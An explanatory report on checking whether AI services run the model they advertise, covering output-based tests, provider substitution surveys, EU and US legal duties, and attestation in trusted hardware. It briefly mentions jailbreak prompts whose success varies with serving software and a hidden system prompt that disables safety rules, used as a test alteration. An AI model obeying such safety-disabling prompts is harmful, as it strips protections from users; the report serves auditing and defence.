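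The same model can give different outputs for the same input, partly because of floating-point rounding, which most proof systems avoid by using integers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary with the chip and the load. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the model process a token, because each part has limited capacity.

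These tiny differences usually matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but one changed token can then alter the rest of the answer. Engineers can prevent this by making the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of load, but the results still match only on the same hardware and software.

The choice of serving software can have a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a reference library, Hugging Face's Transformers. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, solved 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with the reference library but 61.9% with the serving program Ollama. On the same problems, Qwen3 4B's scores varied by less than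 half a percentage point across all six.

Pape and colleagues attribute the differences to some programs having different default settings for turning the model's scores into tokens, which a user can correct, and to others using faster calculations that round differently. The choice of program also changed how often prompts designed to defeat the DeepSeek model's safety training worked, by up to 8.9 percentage points. An auditor might reasonably call that a material change, even though the weights were identical.

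### Replaying an answer with the same seed

Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates rounding differences but leaves the provider little room for others. It relies on the way serving software uses random numbers. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. Common serving programs then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

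zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The noise looks random, but the software generates it from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. Anyone who knows the weights, the seed and the sampling rule can therefore calculate which token the model should have chosen. The check has five steps:

1. The customer sends a prompt with a chosen seed and receives an answer.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. Each position starts from the provider's own earlier tokens, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
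3. The verifier recreates the noise and finds its own preferred token at each position.
4. It gives each position a score, which is the total z for its own token minus the total z for the provider's token. If the tokens match, the score is zero. Very large scores count only up to a fixed limit.
5. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

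Suppose T is 1 and the trusted copy gives "river" a logit of 5.0 and "lake" 4.8. If the noise is 0.1 for "river" and 0.6 for "lake", the totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model should choose "lake". An honest server with slightly different rounding might calculate logits of 5.01 and 4.79, and would still choose "lake". A heavily quantized copy might calculate 5.3 and 4.6. Its totals would be 5.4 and 5.2, so it would choose "river", and the verifier would record a score of 5.4 − 5.1 = 0.3 from the trusted copy's totals.

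More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, but over 95% often match when the provider has made a small change. One token therefore reveals very little, and the verifier has to combine many. A model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one, which reduces the compute needed for this check.

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered system looks more suspicious than one from an honest system. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also report a stricter version that uses only thresholds at which the verifier would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The table gives both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested. Activation-DiFR, a related method, also compares values from inside the model.

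| Method | Change to the system | Tokens checked | AUC | AUC with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit working memory | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Token-DiFR | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
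| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit working memory | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but a checker who wants very few false accusations needs about 1,000 tokens, or two pages of text. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Token-DiFR could not reliably detect the small rise in temperature when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

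The results also depend on which runs count as honest. One honest set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using Hugging Face's software, differed from the reference about as much as the altered system with 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main baseline because they considered the difference too large to ignore. They let users decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise.

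Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures how unlikely the text's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. It doesn't need the seed, but a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of the quantized model until its text was no more unlikely than the original's. The simpler check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

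The method requires the provider to let customers choose the seed and to disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, already supports this. Customers can avoid the requirement by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger model to accept or reject.

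### Comparing values inside the model

If an altered model happens to choose the right token, Token-DiFR gives it a score of zero, even though the calculation behind the choice was different. Activation-DiFR compares the calculations directly. As the provider's software generates each token, it records the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate values inside the network. It then multiplies them by a random matrix, which both sides can generate from a shared seed, to compress them into a few numbers. The verifier does the same with its trusted copy and calculates

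d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖,

where P is the matrix, a is the provider's list of activations, â is the verifier's, and d is the distance between the compressed lists. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations usually remains visible in the short lists.

Two tokens can be enough to detect 4-bit weights. The provider has to change its software and send a small amount of extra data with each answer. With matching hardware, less than half a byte of this data per token was enough to detect 8-bit working memory almost perfectly. The same accuracy required 30 bytes per token when the provider and verifier used different GPUs.

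TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses a single threshold for all models. A separate detector they trained on TOPLOC's data worked much better, but their own method, Activation-DiFR, reached the same accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

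Both methods show only that the text and the activations are consistent with the claimed model. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer and then run the claimed model over the finished text to produce genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would defeat the purpose of cheating, since the provider would still have to run the expensive model. Their argument is only partly convincing, because they also say that processing a finished text is several times faster than writing it. For critical applications, they suggest combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, so that the verifier also checks how the provider chose the tokens.

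### Comparing two sets of answers

A checker who has access only to the interface can't calculate the correct token, but can test whether two sets of answers plausibly came from the same source. Gao and colleagues call this Model Equality Testing. One set comes from the service being checked, and the other from either a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. Comparing the service with its earlier answers also works for closed models, but it shows only whether the service has changed, not which model it was using at the start.

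The test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If p and p′ are answers from the reference and q and q′ are answers from the service, then

MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q).

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

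Chance alone will produce some difference, so the checker needs to know how large a difference to expect. One method is to mix the two collections, then many times divide them at random and recalculate the MMD. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the checker rejects the claim that the models are the same, and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider.

Gao and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each at most 50 tokens long. The median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across several forms of quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written). The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. It detected fine-tuning even when the training examples were code and the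 test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Complete replacement of a model was easier to detect. In comparisons of 13 models, the test detected every swap between different families. It was less reliable within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions 75% of the time. These comparisons used characters instead of tokens, as customers often must, because many services return only plain text. Using characters made quantization harder to detect.

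### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could watch for this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once. The prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, so they look like ordinary traffic. The checker needs a trusted copy of the model, so the test works only on open-weight models unless the developer helps.

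For each prompt, the checker gets one answer from the service and generates 100 with the trusted copy. Every answer then receives a score based on how unusual its words are. If a token was the trusted copy's first choice at that position, its rank is 1, if it was the fifth choice, its rank is 5, and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The checker then finds where the service's answer falls among the m local answers:

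r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m.

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 62 of the 100 local answers and ties with none, r = 0.62. When the service is running the claimed model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a quantized model chooses unusual words more often, its values of r will tend to cluster near 1.

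The last step tests whether the values are spread evenly. With n prompts and the values sorted from smallest to largest, the checker calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

Here (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th value would lie if the values were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the values are unlikely to be this uneven by chance. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, which required 100 paid requests and 10,000 answers from the local copy, each of at most 30 tokens.

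They also considered a provider that sends only some requests to the altered model, and measured average power as this share rises from zero to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, because it would report a change 5% of the time whatever the provider did. For comparison, they ran the MMD test on the same 100 requests, as ten prompts with ten answers each, fewer than Gao and colleagues used.

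| What the provider changed | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safety rules (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

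The rank-based test is very good at detecting a hidden system prompt and moderately good at detecting 4-bit weights. For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, it does no better than the useless test. It was weaker at detecting 4-bit Gemma on programming questions, with a score of 0.136, so the choice of prompts also matters.

### What a determined provider can hide

Cai and colleagues evaluated the MMD test and several simpler checks from the point of view of a provider trying to evade them. They concluded that no existing software method lets users reliably catch a provider determined to cheat through an ordinary interface. Their study came out shortly before the rank-based test.

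The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Models often name their family correctly, but they answered technical questions, such as their size or number format, correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also tell the model to claim another identity. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, the models usually said they were, although some answers showed that they were not.

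Another approach is to train a program to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier researchers had told unrelated models apart this way with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Benchmarks were little better at separating them. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the exam questions in MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%, while on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher. Models with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently.

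The MMD test also performed poorly. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the provider replaced every answer with one from a quantized model. The median in a similar experiment by Gao and colleagues was 77.4%, so a checker can't assume that the test will have its published power on another model. The test worked better on larger models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Honest answers dilute the shift that a statistical test has to detect across the whole sample, whereas a spot check of cryptographic proofs needs to catch only one false answer.

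The rank-based test addresses some of these weaknesses. It doesn't rely on famous benchmark questions or repeated prompts, both of which a provider can recognise and send to the right model. It also detects hidden system prompts and 4-bit weights better than the MMD test with the same number of requests. But its results for 8-bit weights support Cai and colleagues' main conclusion. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows how the test works and reroutes the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

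Some services return the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software alone. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. The checker needs a trusted copy of the model to compare them with, and a provider worried about such checks can stop supplying the probabilities.

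Token-DiFR gets much of its sensitivity from the shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues say Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, where the rank-based test fails. Customers who can't control the seed and don't want to rely on temperature zero must accept a weaker test. Output checks can therefore detect large changes with little cooperation, but need considerably more to detect small ones.

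### How often hosts deviate

Several groups have run these tests on commercial services. They chose their targets by popularity or convenience and used different standards, so nobody can combine the results into an overall rate of substitution.

| Source | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
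| Zhu and colleagues | Four endpoints for three small open-weight models, published 2025 | Two differed from the trusted copy |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Five services offering Llama 3.1 8B, November 2025 | Two were close to their advertised number format, three were further from the reference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, published 2026 | 11 matched a model other than the one named |

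The 2024 survey by Gao and colleagues is the broadest, though its results are now mainly of historical interest. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. Some differences were large, with Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Answers from Perplexity's version also seemed less varied than they should have been, possibly because of an incorrect sampling setting. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

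Model developers also check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a tool for this called K2 Vendor Verifier. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts had only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference version. The tool compares broad statistics about how the model calls other software, so customers can learn from a low score that a service behaves differently, but not whether the host has changed the weights.

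Zhang and colleagues' study of resellers provides the strongest evidence of substitution. They used LLMmap, a fingerprint test by Pasquini and colleagues that turns a model's answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest entry in its database. To measure its accuracy, Zhang and colleagues built six test services, three that ran the advertised model and three that secretly used another. LLMmap was right 96% of the time. It falsely reported a substitution in 3% of trials and missed one in 5%. The MMD test was right 88% of the time and missed nearly 19% of substitutions.

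These error rates are too low to explain 11 failures out of 24. However, the test services used only a few pairs of models, and the closest match in a database isn't necessarily the right one. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but neither matched it well. Their distances from GLM's entry were 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. The test gives good reason to doubt that those services were selling GPT-5, but much weaker evidence that they were using GLM.

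### Telling substitution from error

The 11 failures look quite different from one another when sorted by the model that the fingerprint matched:

- Four endpoints matched a small open-weight model from another developer. One sold as GPT-4o-mini, for example, matched Qwen2.5-7B.
- Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched the company's ordinary chat model.
- Four matched a larger or newer model from the same developer. One sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini-2.0-flash matched Gemini-2.5-flash.
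- One sold as DeepSeek's chat model matched another version of it.

The first six cases fit a seller trying to save money, since the customer gets a model that is probably cheaper to run. The next four are harder to explain that way, because a reseller has no obvious reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for. Careless routing or an unannounced upgrade seems more likely. In all of these cases the customer gets a different model from the one named, but only some suggest fraud. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence does not establish what the operators intended.

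A service can also pass the fingerprint test but perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed but scored poorly on medical exam questions. The cause could have been a technical fault or an alteration too small for a fingerprint to detect, although a drop of 47 points would be surprising for ordinary quantization.

A test can also flag a harmless difference. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B every time. They found that the service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with Cerebras and DeepInfra, two of the three services that differed most from their reference. Both were using an older conversation format with an older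 system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

These cases suggest that after a failed test, a checker should first rule out formatting, the system prompt and the sampling settings, correcting each one where possible and rerunning the test. If the difference remains, the checker can compare the service with several known alternatives as well as the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues did this by measuring how far 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B were from the 16-bit original. Groq's service was close to the original and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit version, as each company advertised.

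A close match with a cheaper alternative would justify asking the provider for an explanation. It would not show whether an engineer had made a mistake or a manager had decided to cut costs, since both would produce the same answers. Finding out would require access to the provider's configuration files and routing records.

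## Audits, records and legal duties

The main argument for audits backed by law is that a regulator with the right powers can demand a provider's configuration files, routing records and internal messages, question the people who changed a system, and fine a company that gives false answers. A provider that sends a fifth of its requests to a cheaper version of the model might pass a statistical test, but its routing software would contain the rule for doing so, and some of the provider's engineers would know about it.

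A regulator can also ask what a system is for, how accurate it is for different groups of people, and who can overrule it, none of which a hash of the weights can show. Two hospitals could run exactly the same weights, one to summarise letters and the other to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A check of the weights would give the same result in both, though a mistake is far more dangerous in the second.

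These powers help identify a model only if the provider keeps records that identify it. The main laws on AI require providers to describe their models and disclose certain changes, but mostly don't require technical proof that the model in use is the one described.

### Versions and changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education and credit, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and often form part of other companies' products. Providers of high-risk systems must draw up technical documentation before selling a system and keep it up to date, according to Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024), a copy of the relevant article. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. Several items bear on the system's identity:

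- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions
- the versions of relevant software or firmware, and any requirements for updating them
- the hardware it is meant to run on, and the forms in which the provider supplies it, such as a download or an API
- changes the provider has planned in advance, and relevant changes it makes during the system's life
- test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign

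An inspector could reconstruct much of the served configuration from these documents. But the list doesn't include hashes, measurements or attestation. The provider chooses the version number, and the signature on a test report shows that a person vouches for the test, not that a machine has measured the model. If a company documented version 2.1 but installed version 2.2 by mistake, its file would be complete but would describe a system that wasn't in use.

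The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run, partly so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require each entry to contain a hash of the model, but a provider could add one, which would make the log much better evidence of which model made a particular decision.

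Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. This definition limits reassessment to material changes, so a provider doesn't have to repeat the process after every driver update. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change qualifies, and outsiders may never hear of one that it considers minor. A published hash would show that the weights had changed, though not whether the change was substantial.

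Most providers of high-risk systems don't have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Vehicles and medical devices also have their own safety rules.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must maintain technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also inform companies that build products on their models. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the release date and methods of distribution among the required information.

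A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), an Italian site's copy of the code, commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* comes closest to requiring technical proof of a model's identity. Its "Model authenticity" field is for evidence of where the model comes from and that it is genuine. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or "the URL endpoint in the case of a service". Providers need to supply this evidence only where it is available.

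A hash identifies a downloaded model, but a URL endpoint is only the address where customers send requests, and the provider can change which model runs there without changing the address. The form therefore gives the weakest evidence for hosted models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to identify by other means.

### What the Commission can inspect

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documentation from developers of the most powerful models, commission independent evaluations of those models, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a provider for answering a request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material.

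According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model only to check the provider's compliance when the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The access itself can be very broad. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to request:

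- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it
- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees

With this access, an inspector could hash the weights on the servers, compare the result with the documentation, and trace a request from the public address to the machine that answers it. The regulation doesn't prescribe these steps. The Commission decides which tools and components it needs for each evaluation.

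The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what its inspectors do. This makes a concealed update harder, because a provider can't easily tune a model to pass tests it has never seen. But the provider still knows about the evaluation, since it has to arrange the access, and the AI Office may discuss the company's internal testing and safeguards with it beforehand. A dishonest provider could use this warning to put the right model in place before the tests.

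Inspectors could guard against this by sending ordinary requests to the public service from an anonymous account, then replaying them on the inspected weights to check whether the service was running the same model. Access to the weights would give them the trusted copy that outsiders lack for closed models. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation describes such a check, but the listed forms of access would make it possible.

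The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any owners or staff they share with a provider and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and may keep a model off the market if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

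These investigative powers are strong, but the Commission uses them case by case. Neither text requires a provider to prove after an inspection that customers are still getting the inspected model.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the largest models. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also publish a justification when it makes a material change to its safety framework, the document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, but this duty does not cover changes to a model. The statute is therefore narrower than Ristea and Mavroudis's summary of it, in which developers must disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to their AI systems.

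The report required by SB 53 includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include a hash or any evidence that the public service runs the model described. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to be truthful, but a false statement can be penalized only if someone discovers it.

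New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. Those audits will help identify which model is deployed only if auditors examine the live service as well as the company's safety procedures.

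The case of xAI's chatbot Grok shows why an incident report needs to identify the system involved. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a fix. The authorities acted quickly without this information, but nobody outside the company could easily confirm that the faulty version was gone.

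### After the auditor leaves

The main objection to relying on audits is that they describe the system only on the day of the test. A provider may change the system prompt the next morning, and the auditor's report will still list the same model name. Frequent inspections shorten the time a change can go unnoticed, but they are expensive, and a provider that switches models hourly could still avoid detection.

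Ansari's September 2026 survey of ways to govern AI systems in use gives some idea of how much the existing tools depend on an honest provider. He divides twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates fifteen as currently deployable. He counts a mechanism as deployable if at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, whether or not it is reliable enough for a regulator.

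He then rates each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who fine-tunes the model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, seventeen fail and three work partially: attested inference, cryptographic signing of the model's calls to other software, and rate limits. He based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly with Ansari on five, but this check did not cover the adversary ratings.

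The survey also found that Amazon, OpenAI and Google all offered services for testing models and reporting the results, but none signed the results cryptographically. Auditors and other readers therefore have to trust that a report names the right model and that nobody has edited the score.

Providers may have deleted old requests by the time an inspector arrives. According to documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period was 90 days. OpenAI also let some customers opt out of having their data kept. These limits protect users' privacy, but an inspector investigating a six-month-old complaint might find the routing rules from that time without any of the model's responses.

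### Attaching the audit to the weights

A technical system can extend an audit beyond the day of the test by recording exactly which model the auditor tested and requiring proof that the live service is running the same one. Imamura's proposal for auditing secret files inside protected hardware has a prototype that scans Python code. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for language models. It is meant for cases where the developer won't share its weights, the auditor won't share its test questions, and neither trusts the cloud company with its secrets.

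The protocol has three stages, each inside a trusted execution environment (TEE):

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit machine, the TEE makes a quantized version. It signs a statement containing the hashes of the original model M and the smaller model M′, which shows that one came from the other. The developer can skip this stage if the original model fits.

2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor first check the TEE's attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases only one overall result, R. It signs a record that binds the hash of the model, the hashes of the test program and questions, and R, and this record goes into a transparency log.

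3. **Use.** When the developer loads a model to serve customers, a TEE compares its hash with the audit record and stops if they differ. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives an answer x, with a signed statement that covers

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R.

The third stage addresses the objection about the day of the test. Every answer carries evidence that it came from the audited weights, so a developer who replaces the model must either lose the audit result or arrange a new audit. The customer can keep the signed statement and show it to a regulator if the answer reveals something the audit missed. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an operator of self-driving cars could use such a record in court after an accident.

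The auditor's questions also stay secret, so the developer can't easily train the model to do well on them.

The prototype shows that the protocol works, though slowly. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the model on ordinary servers with the same number of processor cores or the same hourly price, and in 16-bit form on a GPU.

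| Machine | Number format | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 4-bit | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | 4-bit | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | 4-bit | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU | 16-bit | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

According to the paper's introduction, the protected audit costs 2.2 times as much as one on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as one on a GPU. The first figure matches the table (5.80 / 2.61), but the second is the ratio between an ordinary server and the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At its measured speed, the enclave would need 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes for the GPU.

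Most of this overhead comes from running the model without a GPU, as Nitro Enclaves required. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using GPUs with confidential computing could have an overhead as low as five times. That estimate now looks cautious, because Asad and Grunseid found that well-tuned confidential GPUs typically lost only 1% to 3% of their throughput, although those GPUs were not running this protocol.

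The preparation stage has a more lasting weakness, which is that it lets a developer audit the small model M′ and deploy the original M, on the grounds that M′ is a reasonable approximation. The signed hashes prove that M′ came from M, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's results, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher on exam questions than the 4-bit model in the enclave, partly because of a difference in context size. A regulator concerned with dangerous abilities would be wise to insist on testing the version that customers use.

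The protocol also covers only what the TEE measures. If the provider adds a system prompt or a filter elsewhere in the service, the weights will still match the audit record even though the answers change. The parties must also trust the maker of the TEE hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. They can repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let each customer choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also raises the risk that secrets will be stolen, because breaking any one of the TEEs would be enough to leak the weights.

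No law covered here requires anything like the third stage. Without it, a signed audit record still prevents anyone from altering the score or attaching it to different weights, but customers can't tell whether those weights produced their answers.

### Proving a property without revealing the model

Regulators usually want to know whether a model has a certain property, such as reaching a minimum score on a test or being built from an approved model. Property attestation provides signed evidence of this while keeping the model and its data secret. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for large language models.

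They define a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For fine-tuning, the inputs are the original weights w₀, a dataset D and the training settings, and the output is a new set of weights w₁. The system works as follows:

1. Someone requests an operation and supplies the inputs, with a fresh challenge if the evidence has to be recent.
2. A confidential virtual machine reads the inputs and hashes them.
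3. It runs the operation on its processor and GPU, then hashes the outputs.
4. The processor signs a report covering the operation, the hashes and the GPU's own attestation.
5. The person who made the request can pass this report to any number of customers or regulators, who compare the hashes with reference values from an authority they trust.

The verifiers don't have to contact the machine themselves, so they can all use the same report. Reports on several operations can also form a chain. One might show that fine-tuning turned w₀ into w₁, a second that quantization turned w₁ into w₂, and a third that w₂ scored 91% on a test. A service that attests to H(w₂) could then cite this history without revealing any weights. The chain would support the record of changes that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. At present, that record can be based on the provider's own account.

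The Pile, a well-known collection of training text, takes up more than 800 GB, so it usually stays on an ordinary disk outside the protected memory. An attacker who controls the disk could change a record just before the training software reads it. The software also reads the records in random order, so an ordinary hash of the records as they are read would change whenever the order did.

Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which depends on which records the software reads but not on their order. In a simplified version, the system hashes each record to a number and adds the numbers. If three records hash to 3, 8 and 5, the total is 16 in any order. If an attacker alters the second record so that it hashes to 9, the total becomes 17 and no longer matches. A real multiset hash uses numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find different records with the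 same total.

The prototype used Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and added less than 11% overhead to common operations. The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, the program that Omega's designers used. In their security analysis, they left out side channels and assumed that nobody physically attacks the hardware or swaps the GPU. That assumption is reasonable in a well-guarded data centre, but less so when the company under investigation holds the machine.

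A signed report can prove that a model has a property, such as a score of 91% on a test, but somebody has to decide whether the test measures what matters and whether 91% is enough.

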